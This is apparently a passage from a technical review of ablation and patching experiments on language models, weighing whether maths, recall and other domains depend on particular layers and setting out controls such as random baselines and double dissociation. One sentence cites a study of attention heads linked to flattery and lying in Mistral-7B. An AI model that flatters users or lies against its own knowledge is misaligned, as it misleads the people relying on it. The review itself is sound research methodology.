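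They conclude overall that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, and reasoning on deeper ones. The results in the table call for caution because the knowledge and retrieval tasks used probability scoring while GSM8K used generation, and on MMLU changing the scoring method was enough to shift the damage towards deeper layers. HellaSwag and MathQA are easier to compare, since both used probabilities. MathQA depended on a wider range of layers than HellaSwag, but its largest loss was only 6 points. The LLaMA results on GSM8K also suggest that the task depends more on early and middle layers than on deep ones.

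*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Removing eight attention parts barely changed the MMLU score (62.1 to 62.0) but lowered the GSM8K score from 48.4 to 36.2. Removing eight MLP parts instead lowered MMLU to 59.1 and GSM8K to zero. The researchers point out that the softmax can turn small changes in logits into large changes in probability, and that errors build up over a written answer. Multiple choice compares only a few options at a single step.

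A model that scores zero on GSM8K may have lost more than its arithmetic. After losing eight MLP parts, a Qwen model responded to a word problem with "we are adding the result of first you and your a year". It could no longer write coherent English. A researcher would notice this by reading a few answers, but not from the score.

A wrong written answer also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the individual weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on the same questions in multiple-choice and written-answer formats. Among the questions that the intact model got right in both formats, the reduced model got 39% of those in Swahili and 12% of those in English right only in multiple choice. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Adding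 one worked example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

Scores on free generation also depend on how strictly the checker marks answers. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the damaged model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues counted the second answer as wrong, though it is only less precise.

### Effects that come from the scored tokens

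Some researchers measure how well a model predicts ordinary text from two domains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, show how this can go wrong. They compared GSM8K solutions with Wikipedia articles. In either the first or the last third of a model's layers, they moved each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average, then measured the fall in accuracy at predicting the token three places ahead. The quantity of interest was

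$$(E_{\text{maths}} - E_{\text{prose}}) - (L_{\text{maths}} - L_{\text{prose}})$$

where $E$ and $L$ are the accuracy lost by altering the early and the late layers. It was positive in all five models tested, which would normally suggest that early layers are especially important for mathematics.

However, when Li and colleagues analysed three of the models by type of token, only whitespace showed a positive effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overall effect was +0.025, but it was +0.518 for whitespace and −0.025 for everything else. Altering the late layers had made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, and their accuracy on its whitespace rose from about 2% to at least 79%. Because the maths text contains more separate spaces than the prose, altering the late layers seemed to harm performance on maths less, and the early layers looked more important by comparison.

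In a second test, on ordinary next-token prediction, the early layers seemed slightly more important for content words in maths. This effect largely disappeared when Li and colleagues adjusted for how many of the words the intact model already predicted correctly. An intervention mostly makes correct predictions wrong, so it can lower accuracy more in a domain where the model starts out better.

### An audit of one ablation experiment

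In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang audits a simple experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn to find which ones the copying depends on.

The audit began with an error in existing code. An attention part multiplies each head's result $z_i$ by its own section of an output matrix and adds the products:

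$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{12} z_i W_O^{(i)}$$

To remove head 3, the code should have set $z_3$ to zero. Instead, it zeroed one-twelfth of the entries of $a$, each of which already mixes contributions from all 12 heads. The measured effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The output would not have revealed the mistake, because the faulty version also produces a ranking.

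Huang used log-probabilities because accuracy turned out to be a poor measure. GPT-2 small copied the word correctly 99.5% of the time, so it could lose much of its confidence and still get nearly every answer right. On the comparison task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it scored 0%, so no removal could lower its accuracy.

Half of the 200 copying prompts served to choose the five most important heads, and the other half to test them. On the test prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. None of the random sets reached 0.412, and nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. The p-value is the share of sets that do at least as well, counting the chosen set itself:

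$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1} = \frac{0 + 1}{1000 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

where $k$ of the $B$ random sets match or beat the chosen one.

The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, so the heads that ranked highest on one half were almost certain to beat random heads on the other. That result confirms only that these heads matter more than most, which must be true of some heads in any model.

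A harder test checked whether the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27, which was 0.139 less than the effect on copying. Of the random sets of heads, 7.8% showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads may still specialise in copying, but these results don't support that claim. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads passed the test (p = 0.001).

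Arithmetic is a weak comparison here because GPT-2 small can't do it. A lower log-probability for sums the model never gets right may just mean it has become less likely to write numbers.

The figures apply to single heads in small models, but most of the lessons carry over to layers. Zeroing a whole attention part avoids the mixing error, since the aim is to remove every head. A similar mistake is easy to make when removing a whole layer, because in common software a layer returns the residual stream with its own output already added. Zeroing the returned value therefore also deletes the contributions of all earlier layers. To remove only layer 20, the program should return that layer's input unchanged. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of patching, also usefully checks that replacing activations with their own recorded values changes nothing.

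Comparison with random sets is harder for layers because there are so few of them. A 32-layer model has 28 blocks of five consecutive layers, so a chosen block can be compared with only 27 others, and the p-value can't fall below 1/28, or about 0.036. Many of those 27 also overlap with the chosen block. Huang could average the effects of single heads, but testing a claim about a group of layers requires removing the whole group at once, because layers can compensate for one another.

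### Controls for a claim about a domain

A researcher who wants to show that certain layers matter for arithmetic in particular could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the layers on one set of questions and test them on another, including at least one arithmetic task that played no part in the choice.
2. Remove random groups with the same number of layers, the same arrangement and, if possible, a similar depth.
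3. Test other domains in the same answer format, with questions that the intact model gets right about equally often.
4. In patching experiments, also copy activations from an unrelated prompt, and add random vectors as long as the change that the real patch makes.
5. Take into account how many layers or groups the search tried.

Testing an intervention on a new task is stricter than testing it on new questions of the same type. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for attention heads whose removal produces the symptoms of a particular language disorder. The sets of heads found using different storytelling or explaining tasks overlapped, but removing a set found using one task rarely produced the intended symptoms on another.

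An effect of answer format can be mistaken for an effect of domain. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the neurons that contributed most to processing text from various domains in six models. When two samples had the same subject and format, the selections overlapped by 61% for written answers and 67% for multiple choice. When the subject was the same but the format differed, the overlap was 35%. The study recorded neurons' contributions and did not remove any neurons, but its results suggest that if all the arithmetic questions required written answers and all the medical ones were multiple choice, a removal that seemed specific to arithmetic could instead be specific to written answers.

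Removing the same number of random components may be too weak a control. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes removing 24 attention heads from Mistral-7B that seemed to be involved in both flattery and lying. This changed a logit difference by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for 24 random heads and 0.31 for random heads whose output weights had the same overall size. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the chosen heads' supposed role in flattery and lying. In Gemma-2-2B, however, removing the chosen heads had over six times the effect of removing random heads matched by weight size.

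The arrangement of the disabled weights also matters. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of MLP matrix throughout the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model cut the average length of its responses from 27.4 to 1.0. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights did not shorten them. The effect of disabling a block of five layers should therefore be compared with the effect of disabling other blocks of five layers, not an equal number of scattered weights.

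Patches need similar controls. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares patches to two parts of the same layer. Patching the chosen part restored more of the right answer than patching the other part, but the difference fell from 0.459 to 0.188 when both patches were scaled to the same length. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a prompt that follows the same rule with different words as its unrelated donor. If that donor works equally well, the patch must carry the rule and not the particular words.

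The more layers a researcher tests, the more will seem important by luck, as with the 528 consecutive blocks. To correct for this, a researcher who tests 32 layers one at a time can require p < 0.05/32, about 0.0016, for each layer. Testing only one chosen group on the second set of questions makes this correction unnecessary. Prompts based on the same problem should count as one case when estimating uncertainty.

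An intervention that has a larger effect than a random control may still not be specific to one domain. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, call a set of features specific if random features don't have the same effect. This shows that the choice of features matters, but not that they matter more for maths than for other tasks. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), for example, reports that in an ordinary (dense) model, removing the components linked to a given language disorder did more harm than random removals of equal size, but the harm was hard to distinguish from that of removing the components linked to another disorder.

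### A specificity score

A specificity score combines both comparisons. Let $D$ be the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model loses in a domain:

$$D = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

The score is then

$$S = (D_{\text{target}} - D_{\text{others}})_{\text{chosen}} - (D_{\text{target}} - D_{\text{others}})_{\text{random}}$$

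where $D_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the other domains. Here is an invented example with four-option questions, on which guessing scores 25%:

| Domain | Intact | Layers 14–18 removed | Random blocks removed (average) | $D$, chosen | $D$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 85% | 40% | 64% | 75% | 35% |
| Medicine | 80% | 58% | 69% | 40% | 20% |
| Finance | 75% | 55% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

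With layers 14 to 18 removed, the model loses 75% of its above-chance accuracy in arithmetic and an average of 40% in the other domains, a gap of 35 points. But arithmetic is more fragile in general, since removing random blocks also reduces it by 35% and the other domains by 25%, a gap of 10 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a specificity score of 35 − 10 = 25 points.

To judge whether 25 is large relative to how much the score varies, the researcher can calculate the score for each random block separately and count how many reach 25. The score is also uninformative if the removal is so destructive that every domain falls to 25%, because the model has then lost its ability in all of them. A milder intervention, such as removing fewer layers or only weakening their output, may then reveal a difference between domains.

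### Double dissociation

A high score for one group could still arise because arithmetic is sensitive to that kind of damage. If removing one group harms arithmetic but not social reasoning, the evidence is stronger when removing a second group does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain it, because if arithmetic were more fragile, both removals should harm it more than social reasoning.

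Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such patterns among MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains, on which the models averaged between 81% and 85%. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on each of the other tasks.

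| Source of the neurons | Points lost on other tasks in the same domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern held in both directions between domains, and the test always used a different task from the one used to identify the neurons. However, some tasks within a domain are close variants, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which probably raises the figures in the middle column. Removing whole layers instead of neurons might not have separated the domains, because most of the important neurons for all four were in the same middle and late layers.

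Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show that the components do the reasoning. Suppose layer 10 raises the logits of all digits and layer 20 raises those of all medical terms. Without layer 10, the model fails at sums because it no longer produces digits, and without layer 20, it fails at medical questions because it no longer produces the right terms. A researcher could detect this by asking for the answers to sums in words and for medical answers in numbers, such as doses. Differences in answer length can also produce a false dissociation.

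Han and colleagues considered the related objection that their domains differ mainly in vocabulary. They repeated the analysis of shared neurons on GPT-2, which can represent what the words mean but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. This analysis separated language from the other domains, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

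More than one group of layers, or more than one account of what a group does, might pass all these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

This network had 85 different parts that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Two candidate algorithms were also compared with the network by looking for places where interchange interventions would match each algorithm's predictions every time. This search found 159 matches, with some for both algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid interpretations from 38 to 910,000.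 Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) links this problem to false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. Interpretability methods can similarly find structure in networks with random weights. In one test, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but at no layer were they reliably better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

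The paper also gives a simple example of why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only B. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally small. A researcher can rule out both by setting each component separately. If the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, so B can't be the only component that matters. Setting only B to 1 has the same effect, so A can't be the only one either.

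Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that tiny networks may not be representative of language models. They accept this possibility but think someone would need to show why the problem disappears with size. They still found 3,209 valid parts in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. A more pragmatic reply is that if an explanation correctly predicts what interventions will do, it may not matter that others exist. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't justify saying the model uses one particular algorithm.

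The objection is also weaker against modest claims. Removing layers 14 to 18 lowers the score on a set of arithmetic questions by 45 points, and that measurement remains true however many explanations fit it. The claim that arithmetic takes place in those layers is more vulnerable, because other layers might also be able to do it.

Randomised networks are a poor control for such removals, because a model with random weights answers at chance and has no arithmetic ability to lose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests shuffling labels, which suits this case better. In the invented example, the researcher would randomly assign the labels "arithmetic", "medicine" and "finance" to the questions, repeat the whole search for the most specific block, and record its score. Twenty repetitions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and repeating the full search each time also corrects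 for the number of blocks tried. If shuffled labels often produce a score of 25, the original score is no evidence that layers 14 to 18 have anything to do with arithmetic.

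## What layer removal shows about mathematics, code and factual recall

When researchers remove a language model's layers one at a time, the loss of any one of a few layers makes its mathematics score collapse, while its score on factual questions changes much less. Mathematics answers are much longer than factual ones, which could by itself explain much of this difference, though some researchers conclude that the model does its mathematical reasoning in those layers.

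### Removing one layer at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They zeroed one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy. They did this for four variants of each model:

- the base model, which has only gone through pre-training, where it learns to predict a large body of text
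- a version trained to follow instructions
- a "distilled" version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1
- a version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

The test questions were 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH500, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

In Qwen, removing layer 23 (counting from zero) did the most harm to mathematics. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered maths scores by 60% to 80%, while the most harmful removals lowered TriviaQA scores by only 10% to 30%. The first layers are a separate case because the models couldn't write coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or the first two layers in Llama.

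The critical layers were largely the same in all four variants, at every level of difficulty and in every branch of mathematics tested. Nepal and colleagues infer that these layers acquire their role during pre-training, and that later training refines this structure without creating new reasoning layers. They originally added that factual recall has no critical layers, but in the abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* on the NeurIPS website, they claim only that recall shows smaller drops in performance.

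The stability is good evidence about the effects of later training. It is weaker evidence that mathematics takes place in those layers, because all the variants of a model derive from similar weights and probably share its weak points. The evidence for the location therefore comes mainly from two model families.

Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately. Both parts mattered in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention part did very little.

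Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation by grouping similar token vectors into clusters after each layer. On a prompt made of 14 maths problems with solutions, the clusters changed most around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama. On trivia questions, they hardly changed. The researchers tentatively suggest that the critical layers relate tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators. This analysis only records activations, and the researchers call it exploratory because it used a single prompt per task.

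In the sample answers, both models wrote fluently and followed a sensible plan but got the arithmetic wrong. One problem was to find how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still set up the right division, 120 / 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4.

### Code, summaries and longer reasoning

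Some of the same researchers extended the test to other tasks in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and measured performance on GSM8K, programming problems (HumanEval+) and one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM).

Removing particular layers sharply reduced performance on mathematics and code, but which layers caused the drops varied between models and tasks. Performance on summaries changed little, except when a removal damaged the model's writing in general. Qwen and Llama still wrote mostly fluent text when layers near the sharp drops were removed, so a loss of fluency doesn't explain the drops.

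Removing layer 23, the layer that matters most for Qwen's mathematics, also caused a sharp rise in mismatched brackets in code, so the layer isn't devoted to mathematics. It may help wherever earlier tokens determine exactly which token must come next, as with the answer to a sum or a closing bracket.

Retraining can partly make up for lost layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed eight of Llama's layers, which cut its GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining it on solutions written by the intact model raised the score to 51.5%. Qwen's score fell from 89.4% to 2.1% when seven layers were removed, and rose to 65.2% after retraining. The remaining layers can evidently learn to do much of what the removed layers did, though this training did not fully restore either model's score.

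Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, looked at much longer answers. They removed layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that change the direction of the residual stream least. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, declined gradually. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems on which the model may write thousands of tokens, they report that performance collapsed after they removed one layer and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

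In their more detailed results, the collapse came when a second layer was removed. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and averaged over three ways of removing or merging layers, Qwen3-8B solved about 45% of the AIME24 problems with one layer gone and about 15% with two gone. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that also involves long reasoning, the model did about as well with one layer missing as it did intact.

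Many of the damaged answers repeated themselves in loops. The share that repeated some long phrase at least ten times rose from 10% to 40% after one removal and to 100% after two. Further training nearly eliminated the loops, but accuracy stayed well below the original level in most tests, so the loops did not account for all of the lost accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then removed each layer in turn from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing almost any layer hurt performance on AIME24. They conclude that reasoning depends on layers across the network rather than on a small set. Nepal and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, partly from models in the same family.

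### What answer length can explain

Both results could arise because mistakes build up over a long answer, as they may have done when Sun and colleagues rearranged layers. If an altered model chooses an acceptable token with probability $q$ each time, and one mistake ruins the answer, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $q^n$:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13 \qquad 0.99^{5} \approx 0.95$$

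A layer removal that harms every token equally would lower a maths score by 87% and a trivia score by 5%. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for an effect specific to mathematics.

This is only a calculation, and its assumptions are crude because models sometimes correct their own mistakes and most words in a solution are easy to choose. It may be more realistic to count only the uncertain steps. Suppose a maths solution has eight, a trivia answer has one, and the altered model gets each step right 85% of the time. It will solve $0.85^8 \approx 27\%$ of the maths problems and answer 85% of the trivia questions. The losses of 73% and 15% both fall within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues reported, even though the harm per step is the same.

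The same arithmetic could explain why the number of critical layers seems to grow with the length of the answer. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for three invented layers whose removal causes mistakes at different rates:

| Mistakes after removal | 5 tokens | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tokens | 95% | 13% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 99.5% | 82% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 99.95% | 98% | 67% |

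No layer looks critical when answers are five tokens long, as on TriviaQA. One layer stands out at 200 tokens, as on GSM8K, and all three matter at 4,000 tokens, as on AIME24.

None of these removal experiments compared mathematics with recall at equal answer length, or scored both on fixed text. Nepal and colleagues provide a partial check, because they told half of their eight models to reason before answering trivia questions as well as maths questions. Those models probably wrote longer trivia answers, yet removing layers did little harm to their recall. However, a trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so mistakes elsewhere did not affect the score, whereas a maths answer needed the right final number. XSUM raises a similar problem, since summaries normally earn partial credit for overlapping with a reference. On MMLU, changing the scoring method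 was enough to change which layers seemed important.

Other kinds of study have tried to control for length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), an analysis of activations, reports that token length alone could distinguish MATH-500 problems from a set of factual questions with about 96.5% accuracy. Strict pairwise matching left only 20 examples, so the final comparison used 400 examples with similar length distributions, drawn from a wider pool. Li and colleagues, whose apparent maths effect came from whitespace, scored fixed text, but they weakened whole thirds of a model rather than single layers.

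*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which grafting layers from reasoning-trained models into other models improved their performance in mathematics and, on average, lengthened their solutions. Forcing ungrafted models to write for longer did not consistently produce the same gains. On one set of maths problems, grafting worked better than either of two forced lengths in three of five models, while the shorter forced length worked best in the other two. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the gains from grafting, but the experiment doesn't show how much length contributes to the damage when a layer is removed.

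### Why some layers still stand out

Length magnifies differences between layers but can't create them. If removing any layer did the same harm per token, the curve for mathematics would be low everywhere, without sharp drops at layers 15, 18 or 23.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic that doesn't require a long solution. They gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, all with one-digit answers, and scored only the first token of the answer. In Llama, removing layers near the middle substantially lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the right digit, in a pattern resembling the drops on GSM8K. Some layers therefore matter for arithmetic itself and not only for getting through a long solution. But the experiment had no matching set of one-token factual questions, so it can't show that these layers matter more for arithmetic than for recall.

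Further evidence comes from a January 2026 blog post, *When Less is More*, which gives results for removing each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 GSM8K questions per layer. It also gives the rise in perplexity, which reflects the average harm per token when the model predicts text:

| Layer removed | GSM8K score | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | – |
| 13 | 10% | 1.58 |
| 14 | 23% | 1.44 |
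| 15 | 11% | 1.89 |
| 16 | 27% | 2.20 |
| 17 | 27% | 2.94 |
| 18 | 10% | 2.76 |
| 28 | 59% | 2.00 |

Layers 15 and 18 again stand out from their neighbours, which supports Nepal and colleagues' result. But layer 13 also stands out, and removing any layer from 2 to 18 lowered the score by at least 14 points, so the damage is less concentrated than it would be if only two layers were critical.

The last column is evidence against the simplest version of the length explanation. Removing layer 15 and removing layer 28 raise perplexity by about the same amount, from 15.3 to 17.2 and 17.3 respectively. If the harm per token were also the same in maths solutions, the two removals should lower the GSM8K score about equally. The score was 11% without layer 15 and 59% without layer 28. Across all 32 layers, the correlation between the rise in perplexity and the fall in GSM8K score was close to zero.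 Layer 15 must therefore matter more for some tokens in a maths solution than for ordinary text. Those tokens might be the results of calculations, or any tokens that have to be exactly right, including names and dates.

The 59% is weak evidence that removing layer 28 improves mathematics, because it was the best of 32 results and the blog post's 95% interval for the change runs from −3 to +25 points. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of about 25% on a maths dataset after removing layer 23 from a Mistral model. But in the blog post's tests of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, removing layer 23 lowered the score from 37% to 26%, and removing either neighbouring layer also lowered it.

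Hinostroza and colleagues' other results show why a sharp drop in maths scores should be compared with results on other tasks. In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, removing layer 14 lowered the score on the maths dataset by about 41% but on a programming dataset by only about 1%. Removing layer 16 lowered scores by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Maths scores alone would make both layers look important for mathematics, but would not show that layer 16 is important for almost everything.

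Layer 16 also changes the direction of the residual stream very little. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that later layers amplify its small contribution. A layer can therefore be critical because later layers depend on its signal, even if they change the residual stream much more than it does.

In these experiments, removing a single layer also never produced the opposite pattern, harming recall while sparing mathematics. Fartale and colleagues reported both patterns, but they removed layers, heads and neurons together.

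### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could take Qwen-2.5-7B, remove layer 23, and compare the damage with that from removing other layers at similar depths, using three tests:

1. Ask for sums and facts with one-token answers, choosing questions on which the intact model is about equally confident, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.
2. Give the model correct maths solutions and correct factual passages of equal length, and measure the fall at the results of calculations and at the names and dates. The text is fixed, so one mistake can't lead to another.
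3. Ask for 20 facts in one answer and count it as correct only if all 20 are right.

The first test needs little compute. With 1,000 sums and 1,000 facts, removing each of the 28 layers in turn takes 56,000 runs, each producing a single token.

If length explains the contrast, removing layer 23 should harm one-token sums and one-token facts about equally and ruin the lists of 20 facts. If the layer matters particularly for arithmetic, removing it should harm one-token sums much more than one-token facts and leave the lists mostly intact. Adding one-token questions about closing brackets would test whether the layer supports something that arithmetic and code have in common. It probably does if removing it harms sums and brackets but not facts.

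## Whether different domains depend on different layers

Removing layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B ruins its arithmetic, but it also causes mismatched brackets in code. Different domains might depend on different layers, with arithmetic using one group and social reasoning another. Or they might share layers but use different neurons or attention heads within them.

If different domains depend on different layers, removing different groups of layers should produce a double dissociation, in which removing one group mainly harms one domain and removing another group mainly harms a different domain. If the domains instead depend on different parts of the same layers, removing almost any important layer should harm several domains, and only interventions on smaller parts of the layers can tell the domains apart. A mixture is also possible, such as domains that share early layers but depend on different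 later ones.

### Four domains in the same layers

The strongest evidence that domains are separated within layers comes from Han and colleagues, who found the double dissociations described earlier. Their 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or a story in which Ali wins a competition and one in which Ali loses.

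For each task, they used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of what a patch would do, to rank the MLP neurons. The top 0.1% that they kept is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 2,000 neurons, this means about 457 and 117 shared neurons, respectively, compared with about two for random lists. Tasks in different domains therefore share some of their most important neurons, and tasks in the same domain share more, but still less than a quarter.

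For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, Han and colleagues then altered the neurons chosen for one task while the model performed the other. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, which raises the same-domain average. If each domain counts equally, the average losses are about 19 points within a domain and 2.4 points across domains.

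| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost when altering the domain's own neurons | Points lost when altering other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the last two columns is not statistically significant (p = 0.146).

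The important neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle-to-late layers. Only language also had a substantial number in the early layers. Depth therefore does little to distinguish the other three domains, all kinds of reasoning, from one another.

### How far the neuron results can be trusted

The method makes small losses across domains likely, because Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other version of the problem being tested. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural has almost the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so replacing one value with the other changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron for arithmetic.

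A check in Qwen2.5-32B instead set the neurons to zero or to their average. Losses in other domains stayed below one point, so the separation between domains holds. But losses within a domain shrank from 33 points to between 6 and 8 for formal reasoning, and from 15 to between 2 and 4 for physical reasoning. Most of the original damage therefore came from giving the model misleading information, and the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

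The GPT-2 baseline was meant to rule out shared vocabulary as an explanation. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, below the 25% expected from independent guesses, because it tended to rank the same answer higher in both versions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. The baseline is only partly convincing, because attribution patching can detect little in a model that barely distinguishes between the two problems.

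Comparing the prompts directly is a better check. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39.

Prompt format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and three of the social tasks also use two worked examples. Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons overlap less when the format changes, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

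### What removing a whole layer should do

Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, so the top 0.1% for one domain is about 2,365 neurons. If these were spread evenly over half the layers, each of those layers would contain about 59. Removing one such layer would also delete its attention block and about 29,500 other neurons, including some that are important for other domains. Removing whole layers from that half should therefore harm performance in several domains at once.

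Han and colleagues' results for larger groups of neurons point the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering more neurons made the damage less specific:

| Share of neurons altered | Points lost in the same domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Three of this model's 64 layers contain about 5% of its neurons. Intervening on that many neurons lowers scores in other domains by 17 points, even when a researcher picks the neurons for their importance to one domain. Intervening on three whole layers would probably be even less selective.

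This remains a prediction, because Han and colleagues did not remove any whole layers. They also did not study attention heads, and they chose neurons only by their activations at the last token of the prompt. The model answered immediately, so the results may not apply to long written solutions. None of the tasks came from medicine, finance or law.

A direct test would remove each of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers in turn and run all 46 tasks each time, for a total of 2,944 combinations of layer and task. If removing one layer hurt formal reasoning far more than social reasoning, and removing another did the opposite, the two domains would depend on different layers.

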